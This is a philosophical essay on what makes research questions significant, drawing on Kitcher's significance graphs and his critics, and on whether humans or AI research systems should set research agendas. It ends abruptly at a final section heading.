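# Scientific Significance and Who Sets the Research Agenda When AI Does Research

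## Significant truths, research agendas and AI that does research

Scientific significance is what makes a truth or a question worth investigating. Research needs this standard because truth alone does not determine what to study. Cameras that logged the position of 500 objects in an office once a second would produce 43.2 million true statements a day. Nearly all of them would be new, but no sensible funder would pay for them. If a laptop disappeared, a few of those statements would become worth having, though they would be no truer than the others.

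The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this problem central to his account of science. In 2001 he compared scientists to map-makers, according to the Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2002). Just as maps show what a society cares about, he argued, scientists choose from a potential infinity of subjects the ones that matter to people at the time. On this view, significance depends on human interests. Kitcher at first attached significance mainly to truths, but by his 2011 book he attached it to problems that need solving, as Brown notes in his review of *Science in a Democratic Society*. The later usage is closer to how funders work, since they have to ask whether a question is worth the money before anyone knows the answer.

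A question has epistemic significance when people want to understand its subject, whether or not the answer is useful. For example, many museum visitors want to know why the dinosaurs died out, though they will never use the answer. A question has practical significance when its answer would serve a practical goal, as when a parent wants to know which food causes a child's rash. Many questions have both, such as how lightning works, which people wondered about long before the answer helped them protect buildings.

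A research agenda is the assignment of money, people and equipment to lines of research. A hospital charity has an agenda as soon as it pays for a drug trial and turns down a study of how nurses manage pain, even if nobody wrote down the reasons. In Kitcher's ideal, which he calls well-ordered science, the right agenda is the one that informed and mutually respectful representatives of the public would choose after discussion.

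### Four decisions inside research

"Deciding what to research" covers at least four decisions, and different people often make them. A health foundation with an interest in malaria would face all four:

1. Which ends the research serves. The foundation may want fewer children to die of malaria, or it may want to understand how parasites evolve, and it has to settle how much each matters.
2. Which questions to fund. Fewer deaths could come from a vaccine, from better bed nets or from mosquitoes that cannot carry the parasite.
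3. Which hypothesis or experiment to try next. A vaccine team may have dozens of parasite proteins to choose from and the budget to test four.
4. When to stop. The team may drop a protein after two failed trials, or decide that the evidence for it is good enough to act on.

It is hard to separate value judgments, such as choosing the ends of research, from decisions that look technical, such as choosing the next protein. Deciding when there is enough evidence to stop shows why. Brown describes the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that because mistakes in science have foreseeable consequences, researchers ought to weigh those consequences when they set the standard for accepting a hypothesis. A team testing a vaccine for babies should therefore demand more evidence than a team dating a fossil, even if the statistics look alike. Kitcher builds on this argument, adding that when a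 community of researchers certifies a result as public knowledge, it judges whether the result is significant enough as well as true enough.

Brown explains that Kitcher sorts values into broad ones (ultimate goals and moral commitments), cognitive ones (which kinds of knowledge to seek) and probative ones (which specific problems to solve, and what counts as solving them). Broad values shape the narrower ones, but the narrower ones also influence the broad ones. For example, if the vaccine team learned that the parasite can hide in the liver for years, the foundation might give up on eradication and aim for control.

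### What AI research systems do now

An agentic system chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal. A non-agentic system, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, only answers what someone asks it. The tools that *Does science need autonomous AI?* (Hosseini, 2026) calls autonomous are agentic because they design their own workflows and use whatever other tools are available.

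XtalPi, a drug-discovery firm, owns a laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *With an eye on America, China is beefing up its AI-controlled labs*, an AI model there devises a hypothesis, directs robots to test it and uses the results to improve the next experiment, around the clock and with few people present. The firm chose the goal of new medicines but left the choice of the next experiment to the model. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, instead envisages research in which scientists choose the experiments, while AI continuously checks hypotheses against incoming results and records which hypothesis led to which result. Tests in biomedicine are slow and costly, so a person at least has time to choose.

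AI co-scientists are systems that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses for a goal that a researcher supplies. Such a system can reverse a project's approach even when the goal is fixed. 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes Dewpoint Therapeutics, a company that was looking for ways to dissolve certain clumps of molecules inside cells. Google's Co-Scientist proposed gluing the clumps together instead, which might keep the cell from reading a stretch of DNA called MYC. The researchers found the idea attractive in concept, but that does not show that it works.

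The most detailed figures on AI inside a research organisation come from OpenAI and concern its own staff. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an intern-level research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

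"Well-defined" in that definition implies that somebody has decided what to ask and what would count as an answer before the intern starts. OpenAI wrote that "People still set our research priorities", and that people also judge which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company's usage data complicate this account a little. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The rest needed none, and an agent that does most of a day's work alone makes many small choices about what to try next and when to give up.

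OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by research phase, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. The phases run from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communication. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (units of text). This is weak evidence about who sets the direction of research, because a one-line plan can lead to ten thousand lines of code. The scheme also has no phase for choosing the goals that research should serve.

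OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November 2026 in an update to *Research acceleration*. It estimates that the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by the kind of work, from 79% for jobs that involved monitoring a training run to 25% for those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

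In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real research work than popular forecasts and benchmarks imply. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These claims are compatible because a system can speed up AI research considerably and still fall short of the forecasts.

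The interviews in the November report are more direct evidence of who judges significance than success rates on assigned tasks, which show little about it. Researchers who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

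Some staff told the company that agents lack research taste, the skill of telling which problems, hypotheses and approaches are worth pursuing. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that one pretraining specialist believed he was still a better judge than the agents of which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last. These are all self-reports, and people are not impartial about who had an idea.

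Employees of OpenAI, a private company, have made a decision about the research agenda for its AI. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company could probably make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that. It does not prioritize this because it considers two other goals more urgent: AI that improves AI, and automated research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards.

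AI companies now also do science themselves. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* calls this unusual, since they sell to accountancies without practising accountancy. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says they "genuinely care" about the endeavour, while the article's guess is that science is the best way to improve their models. So humans can control a research agenda without the public controlling it, and OpenAI's assurance covers only human control.

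### Two positions on human direction

Human direction is the requirement that accountable people judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human goals. People disagree about whether it can continue when research is automated.

One position holds that people can keep the judgments of significance and delegate the rest to AI. Its defenders can grant that a research agent makes thousands of choices, but hold that these are all choices of means to ends that people supplied, and that people can check them against those ends. Funders already work this way. A foundation's trustees, for example, direct malaria research without being able to run an assay. Defenders can hold this position even if AI is very capable. Kitcher, in Brown's account, thinks that nobody is an expert on value judgments. If so, being better at chemistry than every chemist does not give a system a better claim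 to rank one disease above another.

Current practice gives this view some support. 张 concludes that in open-ended science, deciding what to ask and what sort of answer would be meaningful is still fundamentally a human task, and cites the economist Ajay Agrawal, who considers posing the question the most valuable part of research now. But the way people and machines divide the work in 2026 cannot show that the division will last.

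The opposing position holds that a system cannot do research well unless it judges significance at every step, because each step also presents far more truths than anyone could use, and no one can specify at the start which to pursue. 张 reports that a molecular geneticist at Stanford gave an AI system called Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows, and the system overlooked the column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. It found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after she corrected it. The task was clear enough, but the system missed which part of the data mattered. The case also gives the other side some support, since a person supplied the missing judgment from outside and the work then succeeded.

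Researchers who want to automate AI safety work start from a similar premise. Baig, Joren and Benton write that automating it will require models that perform well at tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as generating or evaluating research ideas. *Does AI speed up research?* makes an economic version of the argument, using the example of a person and a robot who each pick four apples from a tree. The robot is cheaper but reaches only the low branches, so it leaves the tree in a different state and cannot simply replace the person. The essay estimates that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. It attributes this limit to a lack of taste. The estimate predates the gains that OpenAI measured between March and October, though those were on tasks that researchers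 had already picked.

If this second position is right, people must either accept mediocre research from a system that has no sense of what matters, or use a system that has one and let it make judgments they meant to keep for themselves.

Defenders of human direction can reply that "judging significance" has two meanings. A system might work out what matters given the ends that people have set, or it might judge which ends are worth having. They can let AI do the first but not the second. Pachocki makes a similar distinction between goal alignment, where an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and value alignment, where it holds high-level principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions are unclear or conflict. He concedes that the boundary can blur, because an AI that truly cares about a goal has to infer the intent and values behind it. Kitcher's view that factual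 commitments and value judgments develop together during inquiry raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent on the malaria project finds that a protein is useless for a vaccine but may explain how the parasite evolved. Whether to follow the lead depends on how much the foundation cares about understanding for its own sake. The foundation may never have settled that, and the agent has to act before it does.

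## Why significance depends on human interests

The malaria foundation could choose more easily if the value of understanding the parasite were a fact about the world that it could look up. Kitcher used to think significance was something like this. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus 2008) reports that Kitcher treated the question of which truths are significant as unproblematic in 1993, but argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that the answer depends on what a community cares about. *Science and the Common Good* (2002), a response to the 2001 book, treats this change as his main departure from his earlier views.

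His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A map has to leave out most of its territory, and what it should leave out depends on what people will use it for.
2. Most truths are as uninteresting as the office cameras' records, so scientists also have to select, and they look for significant truths.
3. If significance did not depend on human interests, there would have to be some aim of science that picks out the significant truths whatever people happen to care about.
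4. The aims that philosophers have proposed (finding laws, unifying knowledge, tracing causes and giving objective explanations) all fail to do this.
5. Significance therefore depends on the interests of a particular community. Some of these interests are practical and others come from curiosity.
6. Interests settle which questions people ask, but they do not settle which answers are true.

*Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown, 2010) illustrates the point about maps with three examples. A topographic map shows changes in elevation but is little help to someone crossing a city. An electoral map shows districts and how they voted, but no roads or rivers. A subway map distorts the geography and may not show which way is north, but it is easier to use because of what it leaves out. Kitcher sees "no good reason to believe in the ideal atlas", a set of maps that would serve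 every purpose, because people have too many purposes and the purposes compete. Contour lines, for example, would make a subway map worse. Only the territory itself, not any map of it, has enough information for everybody.

The analogy with maps does not prove much about science by itself, because science could still have a single purpose that determines which truths matter, even if maps serve many purposes. So Kitcher goes through the candidates for that purpose and asks of each, "What would be so valuable about gaining that?"

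### The search for an aim that everyone must share

In *The Trouble with Scientism*, Kitcher describes the idea that scientists should look for laws of nature as a holdover from an age when people hoped to work out the Creator's rulebook. People who don't believe in the rulebook need another reason to look for laws. Kitcher agrees that generality is valuable, partly because one general answer can settle many questions at once, which makes laws useful for answering questions people already have. But other questions matter even though nobody expects a law from them, such as where the fault lines run in Southern California. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, Kitcher (2013) adds the questions of when human language evolved and which organism is the natural host of the Ebola virus, and says they are significant apart from any practical use. Ebola is a poor example of this, since finding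 the host could save lives, but the question about language supports his claim.

On the unification view, a truth matters if it helps to join the sciences into one system, with physics at the bottom. Brown reports that Kitcher doubts this view because scientists have reduced only a few laws or small clusters of laws to more basic ones, much of biology and psychology does not consist of laws at all, and nobody knows how to define the vocabulary of psychology in physical terms.

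In the 1980s Kitcher proposed a related idea, that theories explain by unification, which means deriving many varied conclusions from a few patterns of argument. But a single pattern can be used to derive any claim C from "God wills that C", so he needed a measure of how strict a pattern is. He also needed a way to weigh the number of patterns against their strictness, and how varied the conclusions are against how many there are. Kitcher now thinks that unification is one virtue an explanation can have, and that it matters in some parts of science but not others.

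In the eighteenth century the physician John Arbuthnot studied the register of births in London from 1629 to 1710 and found more boys than girls in every year. A complete causal account would follow each sperm, egg and embryo, and a reader could finish it without learning why boys always outnumbered girls. Evolutionary theory gives a better answer. If one sex is scarce among adults, parents who tend to have children of that sex will have more grandchildren, so natural selection pushes the adult ratio toward one to one. Boys are more likely than girls to die before puberty, so more boys have to be born for the adult numbers to be equal.

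Causal accounts also fail to separate important truths from trivial ones. A stapler's position at noon helps cause its position a second later, so even the truth about where it was at noon belongs to some causal story. Ranking truths by the number of explanations they contribute to would not help, because every truth contributes to infinitely many, according to the argument Brown reports.

Kitcher considers objective explanation the most promising of the traditional aims. On this view, certain facts ground good explanations whether or not anybody asks for them, and scientists should collect those facts. But people ask why something happened, how it works, what it is made of and how it is possible at all, and different facts bear on each question. A collection that covered every possible question would include every banal truth, and to shorten it someone would have to decide which questions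 count. Kitcher still holds that scientists give objective explanations, but "only against the background of our questions and our interests".

This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of candidates is. A critic can say that philosophers have not yet found the right aim. Kitcher answers that any new candidate would also have to include the truths that matter and exclude the mundane ones, without mentioning what people want to know. The failures so far make success look unlikely, but they do not show that it is impossible.

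### Why counting truths does not help

Magnus considers a simpler proposal, that a truth is significant if it leads to the discovery of more truths. A good index to the footage from the office cameras would lead to millions of truths about staplers, but the index would be worth having only if those truths were worth knowing. If they matter only because they lead to still more truths, the same problem recurs until we reach truths that matter for another reason.

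The number of truths an inquiry could yield is a poor measure of its significance, because for most inquiries that number is infinite. If a rod is longer than one metre, it is also longer than a half, a third and a quarter of a metre, and so on without end. A theory of gravity also implies infinitely many truths, and the two lists can be paired off item by item, so neither is longer than the other. Magnus concludes that nobody can rank such infinities without first judging how significant the truths in them are.

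If set B contains every truth in set A and others as well, B seems to be worth more than A, and no counting is needed to compare them. Magnus gives two reasons why this is little help. First, few scientific theories are related in this way. Genetics, for instance, does not contain geology. Second, someone who thinks that significance depends on interests can also agree that the larger set is worth more. The rule leaves open how much the additional truths are worth, which a funder has to decide.

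The lack of a general measure of significance also affects how much evidence scientists should demand. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of the 2001 book, Kitcher notes that the surest way to avoid accepting a falsehood is to accept nothing. Scientists risk error to gain something, and philosophers have tried to measure that gain in general terms, such as content or explanatory power. Kitcher replies that significance is "thoroughly context-dependent", so there is no general rule for weighing it against the risk of error.

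### Natural curiosity

The regress has to stop at root questions, which are questions or goals that people value for their own sake. Other questions are significant because of their connections to these, which Kitcher draws in diagrams called significance graphs. Some root questions come from practical goals, and the rest are broad questions such as what our hominid ancestors were like or what is out there in the night sky.

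The broad questions come from what Kitcher calls natural curiosity. In a passage Magnus quotes, he says that people's capacities and the cultures they grow up in make some aspects of nature surprising to them, and that "We expect other people to see the point of such questions". He relies on the ordinary idea of healthy curiosity, so not everything that someone has wondered about counts. People think something is wrong with a person who obsesses over trifles or is curious about nothing, but they tolerate a good deal of variety in between. Kitcher admits that this answer will disappoint anyone who wanted a grand theory.

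Without curiosity, his account would become what Magnus calls a crude pragmatism, in which truths matter only because they help people control nature. The museum visitors' question about dinosaurs would then matter only if the answer had some use, such as helping geologists find minerals.

Truth is not relative just because significance depends on human interests. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Kitcher as claiming that the sciences sometimes deliver the truth about a world independent of human cognition. The map analogy fits this claim. Passengers' needs explain why a subway map shows stations and leaves out hills, but a map that puts two stations in the wrong order is incorrect whatever passengers need.

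The philosopher Jeremy Simon objects that if science aims at significant truth, and significance depends on the community, then a social revolution could turn a good experiment into something that is not science. Magnus replies that this conflates different ways of being unscientific. He imagines using careful methods to find out how often the letter "e" appears in a university library. The work would be competent and the answer could be correct, but people might refuse to call it real science because it is trivial. A change in what people care about can make research trivial in this way, but it cannot make the methods unreliable or the results false.

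On Kitcher's view, a being with great scientific ability but no human curiosity could not find people's root questions by studying nature alone. As Kitcher puts it, "Bits of nature do not shout out 'Examine me!'" The being could still learn what people wonder about by studying them, as an anthropologist learns what a foreign community holds sacred. If it had a different curiosity of its own, it would have root questions too, but they would be significant for it and not necessarily for anyone else.

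### Is curiosity a strong enough foundation?

Brown thinks curiosity is too weak to support the significance of science. His sharpest objection applies Kitcher's own test to curiosity. Kitcher rejected laws and unification because nobody could say what would be so valuable about having them. But if someone asks what would be so valuable about knowing what early hominids were like, Kitcher can say little more than that people with healthy curiosity want to know. A believer in laws could equally say that anyone who doesn't care about laws is dull.

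Kitcher has a fairly good reply. *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* (Grimm, 2008) describes a view on which curiosity is like thirst, because satisfying it seems good in its own right, apart from any other benefit. On this view, the answer to "What is so good about that?" is that somebody wants it. The believer in laws cannot give this answer without changing position, because the original claim was that laws matter whether or not anyone cares about them. If laws matter because people are curious about them, Kitcher is right. The comparison has limits, though, since thirst usually indicates that the body needs water, and it is less clear what need, if any, curiosity about hominids indicates.

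Brown also doubts that curiosity would count for much against urgent practical needs. Public spending offers some support for this. American Scientist's review of Kitcher's book notes that the US National Institutes of Health, which justifies its research by the benefits for health, has a budget many times larger than the National Science Foundation's. But governments also pay for telescopes that have no medical use, so practical needs have not displaced curiosity altogether. A small share of the budget shows only that people give curiosity less weight, which Kitcher can accept.

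Kitcher has more trouble with the fact that people are curious about different things. Brown cites Salvador Luria, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist who admitted to "a lack of enthusiasm" for the big problems of the universe and the early Earth. If even eminent scientists do not share one another's root questions, Brown argues, Kitcher must either downgrade whole fields or let each field's specialists decide for everyone that their own questions matter. The second option would be hard to reconcile with his wish for a democratic agenda. Kitcher could reply that people need not share every root question, and that Luria was presumably curious about how living things work, which is on Kitcher's list. This reply keeps curiosity as a source of significance but gives up much of the agreement that the word "natural" suggests.

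### Brown's genuine problems

Brown's alternative comes from the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. Peirce distinguished real doubt from doubt that exists only on paper. A walker who reaches an unexpected fork in the path has a real doubt, because she cannot go on until she forms a view about which way to go. A philosopher who writes down "Is an evil demon deceiving me?" has only a paper doubt, because he can carry on as before. Dewey placed the problem in the situation rather than in the person's head. When a doctor prescribes the usual antibiotic and it fails, she feels uncertain because something really has gone wrong with the treatment.

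For Brown, research is significant only if it addresses a genuine problem of this kind, meaning one that disrupts something people are doing. Its significance depends on how important the activity is and how badly the problem disrupts it. Slight uncertainty about the side effects of vaccines is very significant because vaccination is so important. A problem that undermined the foundations of high-energy physics could also be very significant, even to someone who considers the field unimportant. The activity need not be useful in the ordinary sense, and Brown's examples include composing a concerto.

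This handles some cases better than Kitcher's account does. The evil demon would have implications for every branch of science, so a diagram could connect it to almost any question, but no working scientist worries about it. Brown also points to fields such as chaos theory and computer science, which he thinks attracted intense interest before they had many connections to older questions.

But Kitcher can also put his test to Brown and ask what is so valuable about the activity that the problem disrupts. Magnus mentions that Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle considered alchemy important. Alchemists had an established practice, and their experiments must often have gone wrong in ways that left them unsure how to proceed. We can't say how much those problems mattered without saying how much alchemy mattered, and the obvious grounds for judging that are practical goals and curiosity. Brown answers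 that practices come to matter through a complicated history, and that we can be more certain that they matter than of any theory of why. That may be true of medicine, but it gives little guidance to a funder who is unsure whether a practice deserves to continue. Brown's account explains well what makes a problem urgent for people already engaged in an activity, but it needs something like Kitcher's account to explain which activities are worth pursuing.

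A being without human curiosity would be better able to recognise significant problems on Brown's view than on Kitcher's, because it could run into genuine problems by taking part in an activity that can break down. If it joined a vaccination programme, a failed batch would obstruct its work as much as anyone else's. It would have more difficulty recognising problems in activities it took no part in. Brown says judging those problems requires both knowledge of the practice and "some sort of sympathetic connection to the practitioners".

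### Intrinsic epistemic value

Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout reject the claim that significance always depends on interests. In their 2005 book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, which Magnus quotes, they count a truth as significant if knowing it promotes human well-being or has intrinsic epistemic value. They hold that discovering the truth about the physical or social structure of the world is valuable in itself. On their view, physicists had a reason to look for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by the standard theory of particle physics, even if the search never had any practical use.

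Many scientists would probably find it natural to think that a discovery can be significant whether or not anyone is interested in it. This view also explains why people can feel that a discovery was worth making even if they had never wondered about it. And if everyone lost interest in physics tomorrow, it would be odd to say that the only thing of value lost was some entertainment.

Magnus complains that Bishop and Trout give no argument that these reasons are objective. Kitcher could add that the word "structure" brings back the old difficulty. The arrangement of 500 objects in an office is part of the physical structure of the world, and Bishop and Trout presumably do not want physicists to study it. If they say they mean deep or fundamental structure, they need to explain what makes it deep, and they would probably answer that it involves laws or unifies many phenomena. Kitcher could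 also say that people become curious about discoveries nobody had wondered about when they hear of them, and that they had the capacity for this curiosity all along.

These replies put the burden of proof on Bishop and Trout but do not refute them. In *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher is similarly cautious about the wider claim that some ends are objectively worthy whatever people prefer. He doubts that anyone can separate what is good for a person from what that person would want on reflection, but accepts that others may find a way to develop such a view.

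If Bishop and Trout are right, human curiosity is at most a helpful guide to root questions. A being without it could in principle discover that the structure of matter is worth understanding, and people who found the subject boring would be missing something. But the being would still need some way to recognise intrinsic value, and Bishop and Trout's examples do not supply one. The physicists who chose to look for the Higgs boson, for example, already had human curiosity.

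## How intermediate questions inherit significance

Nobody can run an experiment on a question as broad as how living things grow, so scientists work on narrower questions, such as how a cell switches off a gene. Few people outside the field are curious about these questions or have any use for the answers. The narrow questions have derived significance, meaning they matter only because answering them helps with another question or goal that matters.

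Kitcher's significance graphs consist of nodes with arrows between them. In the definition Magnus quotes, a node can be a question that people in a field are working on, a claim they make, a piece of equipment such as a microscope, a technique, or a part of the natural world such as a species of worm. An arrow means that the node it points to inherits significance from the node it comes from. On the malaria project, an arrow would run from "How can we prevent malaria?" to "Which proteins are on the parasite's surface?", because the foundation cares about the proteins only if they help with prevention. Root questions and goals have no arrows pointing into them.

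Brown describes several kinds of connection. Researchers may have to answer a technical question before they can answer a larger one. Data can matter as evidence for a claim, and an experiment can matter because a theory suggests it. Connections can also run from practical needs to theory. The need for a vaccine, for instance, can give significance to the question of how the immune system remembers an infection.

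Each graph shows what people in the field know at a particular time about how their questions are connected. When they learn something new, they may have to redraw it.

One of Kitcher's graphs covers part of developmental biology and includes the broad question of how organisms develop. An animal grows from a single cell by cell division, so the mechanisms of division inherit significance from development. Division depends on which genes are active, so how genes are switched off inherits significance from division. A biologist who spends a career on one gene-silencing protein can trace its importance to the wish to understand how an egg becomes an animal.

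Kitcher calls this graph "extremely partial" and draws a second one that shares some of its nodes. A graph for a whole field will include different things from a graph that explains why one discovery matters, but he considers them compatible, as a subway map is with a topographic one. Magnus therefore warns against treating any single graph as a real structure that scientists have found in the world.

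### Syphilis before and after the bacillus

Magnus takes an example from Ludwik Fleck's history of syphilis research. Before anyone found the bacillus that causes the disease, researchers studied how the number of cases varied with climate and season, hoping to find a clue to the cause or a treatment. The root of Magnus's graph is the question of how to maintain human health. Significance passes from there to "What causes syphilis?" and "How can syphilis be treated?", and from these to the question about climate and season.

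Once researchers had found the bacillus, they no longer needed clues from the weather. The question about climate lost the significance it had inherited, and questions about the bacillus became significant instead. A discovery half a world away would have removed an epidemiologist's main reason to keep counting cases in the tropics.

People wanted to be free of syphilis as much after the discovery as before it; only their knowledge had changed. So although the significance of root questions depends on what people care about, derived significance also depends on which answers in fact help with which questions. A question can also regain significance if its answer has a new use. If a hospital had to decide how many nurses to hire for the winter, the seasonal figures would matter again.

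### Adding numbers to the graph

A significance graph shows which questions matter, but a funder needs to know more. Magnus notes that the graph does not show how much more significant one node is than another, and that it does not combine the interests of people who start from different root questions. The example below adds numbers to the syphilis graph. The numbers and the calculation are illustrative and do not come from Kitcher or Magnus.

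Suppose a health ministry values the defeat of syphilis at 100 points, 60 for preventing new infections and 40 for curing people who already have the disease. Each arrow gets a probability, which is the chance that answering the question it points to would achieve what the arrow comes from. To find the value of a question, take each arrow that points to it, multiply the value at the start of the arrow by the arrow's probability, and add up the results:

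V(question) = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + …

Say there is a 50% chance that knowing the cause would let doctors prevent new infections, and a 50% chance that an answer about treatment would lead to a cure that patients can get. The question about the cause is then worth 30 points and the question about treatment 20. If the seasonal figures have a 20% chance of revealing the cause and a 10% chance of answering the question about treatment, they are worth 6 + 2 = 8 points. We can add these values because prevention and cure are separate benefits.

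After the discovery, the ministry still has no way to prevent or cure the disease, so the 100 points are still there to be won. But the questions are different:

| Question | Value before the discovery | Value after it |
|---|---|---|
| What causes syphilis? | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | Answered |
| How can syphilis be treated? | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 |
| How does syphilis vary with climate and season? | 30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 8 | 0 |
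| How can doctors test for the bacillus? | Nobody could ask it yet | 60 × 0.4 = 24 |
| Which chemicals kill the bacillus? | Nobody could ask it yet | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |

The value of zero follows Magnus, who removes both arrows to the question about climate. Assigning numbers also allows an arrow to weaken without disappearing. If the seasonal figures still had a 1% chance of leading to a treatment, they would be worth 0.2 points.

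The ministry would also have to weigh these values against costs. Before the discovery, a study of the seasonal figures might cost 1 unit of money if hospitals had already recorded them, while the search for the cause might cost 10. The seasonal study would then yield 8 points per unit and the search only 3, so it could make sense to start with the less valuable question.

### People set the roots and AI derives the rest

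The probabilities in this example are estimates about the world, which a chemist or a machine might make better than a minister. The points for prevention and cure are the ministry's own priorities. Defenders of human direction can therefore propose that people set the roots of the graph and AI derives everything else.

On Magnus's reading, Kitcher has representatives of the public choose the root questions, while human experts use the best knowledge available to work out which projects inherit significance from them. The proposal keeps this division but gives the experts' job to AI.

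King (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calling the importance of a question "partly epistemic and partly social". An AI system can estimate how far an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty, connect fields or make further experiments possible. It can also start from a human goal, such as curing a disease or using less energy, and work backwards to the uncertainties that stand in the way. But he says it cannot determine on its own which human needs should come first.

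The proposal corresponds to level 4 on King's 0-to-5 scale of autonomy. The system forms subsidiary questions and runs experiments within a broad domain, while people set the high-level goals, resources and ethical limits and decide when to review the work. At level 5, the system can also identify important problems itself. King says current systems usually work in domains people chose and rarely decide independently which problems are important.

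Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, was an early and very narrow case of this division of work. Its designers chose the subject, and Adam selected experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis.

King expects later systems to do this on a much larger scale. They would break a broad hypothesis into smaller claims, decide which to test first and revise the plan after each result, since one claim can fail while the rest of the hypothesis survives. Such a system could have dropped the seasonal studies of syphilis as soon as somebody reported the bacillus. These are expectations, and how well AI chooses questions would have to be measured separately.

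A system might also find arrows that nobody has drawn. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected two sets of papers. One set linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to more viscous blood, and the other linked fish oil to less viscous blood. No paper had connected the syndrome directly to fish oil, but the two sets together suggested that fish oil might help patients. This was a reason to draw an arrow from the treatment of Raynaud's syndrome to fish oil. King thinks machines are well suited to finding such connections because no person can read enough papers, though he warns that most possible paths through a large network of concepts are scientifically meaningless.

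Even a very good system can only derive significance from what is known at the time. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in peas received no recognition until years after his death, and Magnus thinks that even ideal deliberators in the nineteenth century would not have chosen it. They could ask the root question, how heredity works, but had no good reason to draw an arrow from it to peas. Magnus rejects the idea that funders should follow the correct graph, even if it contained this arrow all along, because people who already knew all the correct arrows would never decide to do the research that reveals them.

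King recommends a portfolio that keeps some unlikely but potentially transformative ideas alongside safer work. That would give a project like Mendel's a better chance, though somebody would have to decide how much of the budget to spend on unlikely ideas.

Human experts would have missed the significance of Mendel's work too, so his case is not an objection to AI in particular. The proposal has four other problems, which would remain even if the system estimated every probability correctly.

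### How much each root matters

The ministry gave prevention 60 points and cure 40. If it reversed these weights, a test for the bacillus would be worth 16 points and the search for chemicals that kill it 18, so the search would come first. No fact about the bacillus could show which ranking is right. If people give the system a list of roots without weights, it has no way to rank projects that serve different roots.

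Kitcher, in *Unacceptable Images*, describes a real choice of this kind. Molecular biologists persuaded the US Congress to fund the Human Genome Project at about the same time as physicists failed to get funding for the superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator that would have cost roughly ten times as much. The physicists had a good derivation from a root question, since they could explain in detail how the accelerator would help them study the constituents of matter, but the politicians judged other demands more urgent. Kitcher argues that even the purest physics relies on a judgment like this, because equipment, time and talent are limited and there are many other ways to extend the graphs that scientists have inherited.

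Defenders of the proposal can ask people to set the weights as well as the roots. The system could work out how precise the weights need to be. In the example, the test comes first whenever prevention gets more than about 43 of the 100 points, so a ministry that is sure prevention deserves at least half does not have to argue about the exact figure. This works well with two health goals. It would be much harder with fifty goals as different as curing syphilis and finding out when language evolved, because people may have no settled weights for the system to use.

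### Research that serves several roots

Supporters of the genome project often stressed its medical benefits in public. Kitcher reports that in private, politicians talked more about the economic benefits and scientists about how the data would help basic biology. The project inherited significance from all three goals.

A project that gets its significance from several sources is worth more, but it is also less clear how it should continue. Kitcher discusses Dolly, the cloned sheep, who mattered partly because of broad questions about development and partly because of what cloning promised for farming and medicine. After Dolly, one researcher might want to know what changes inside a cell as it becomes specialised, and another might want to breed a better pig. Kitcher imagines a row of researchers between these two, each with slightly different priorities from the next. They could all agree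 to clone another mammal and then disagree about which mammal, which cells to use and what to measure. If people told an AI system only to continue the research on cloning, it would have to adopt some set of priorities from this range.

It could not work out the right position from past budgets because, as Magnus points out, any allocation of money is compatible with indefinitely many significance graphs. A community might pay to clone sheep because it wants to understand development, because ranchers would benefit, because people find sheep interesting, or for some mixture of these reasons. Records of the reasons people gave when they approved the money would help, though the genome project suggests that those reasons can depend on the audience.

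### Discoveries that suggest new roots

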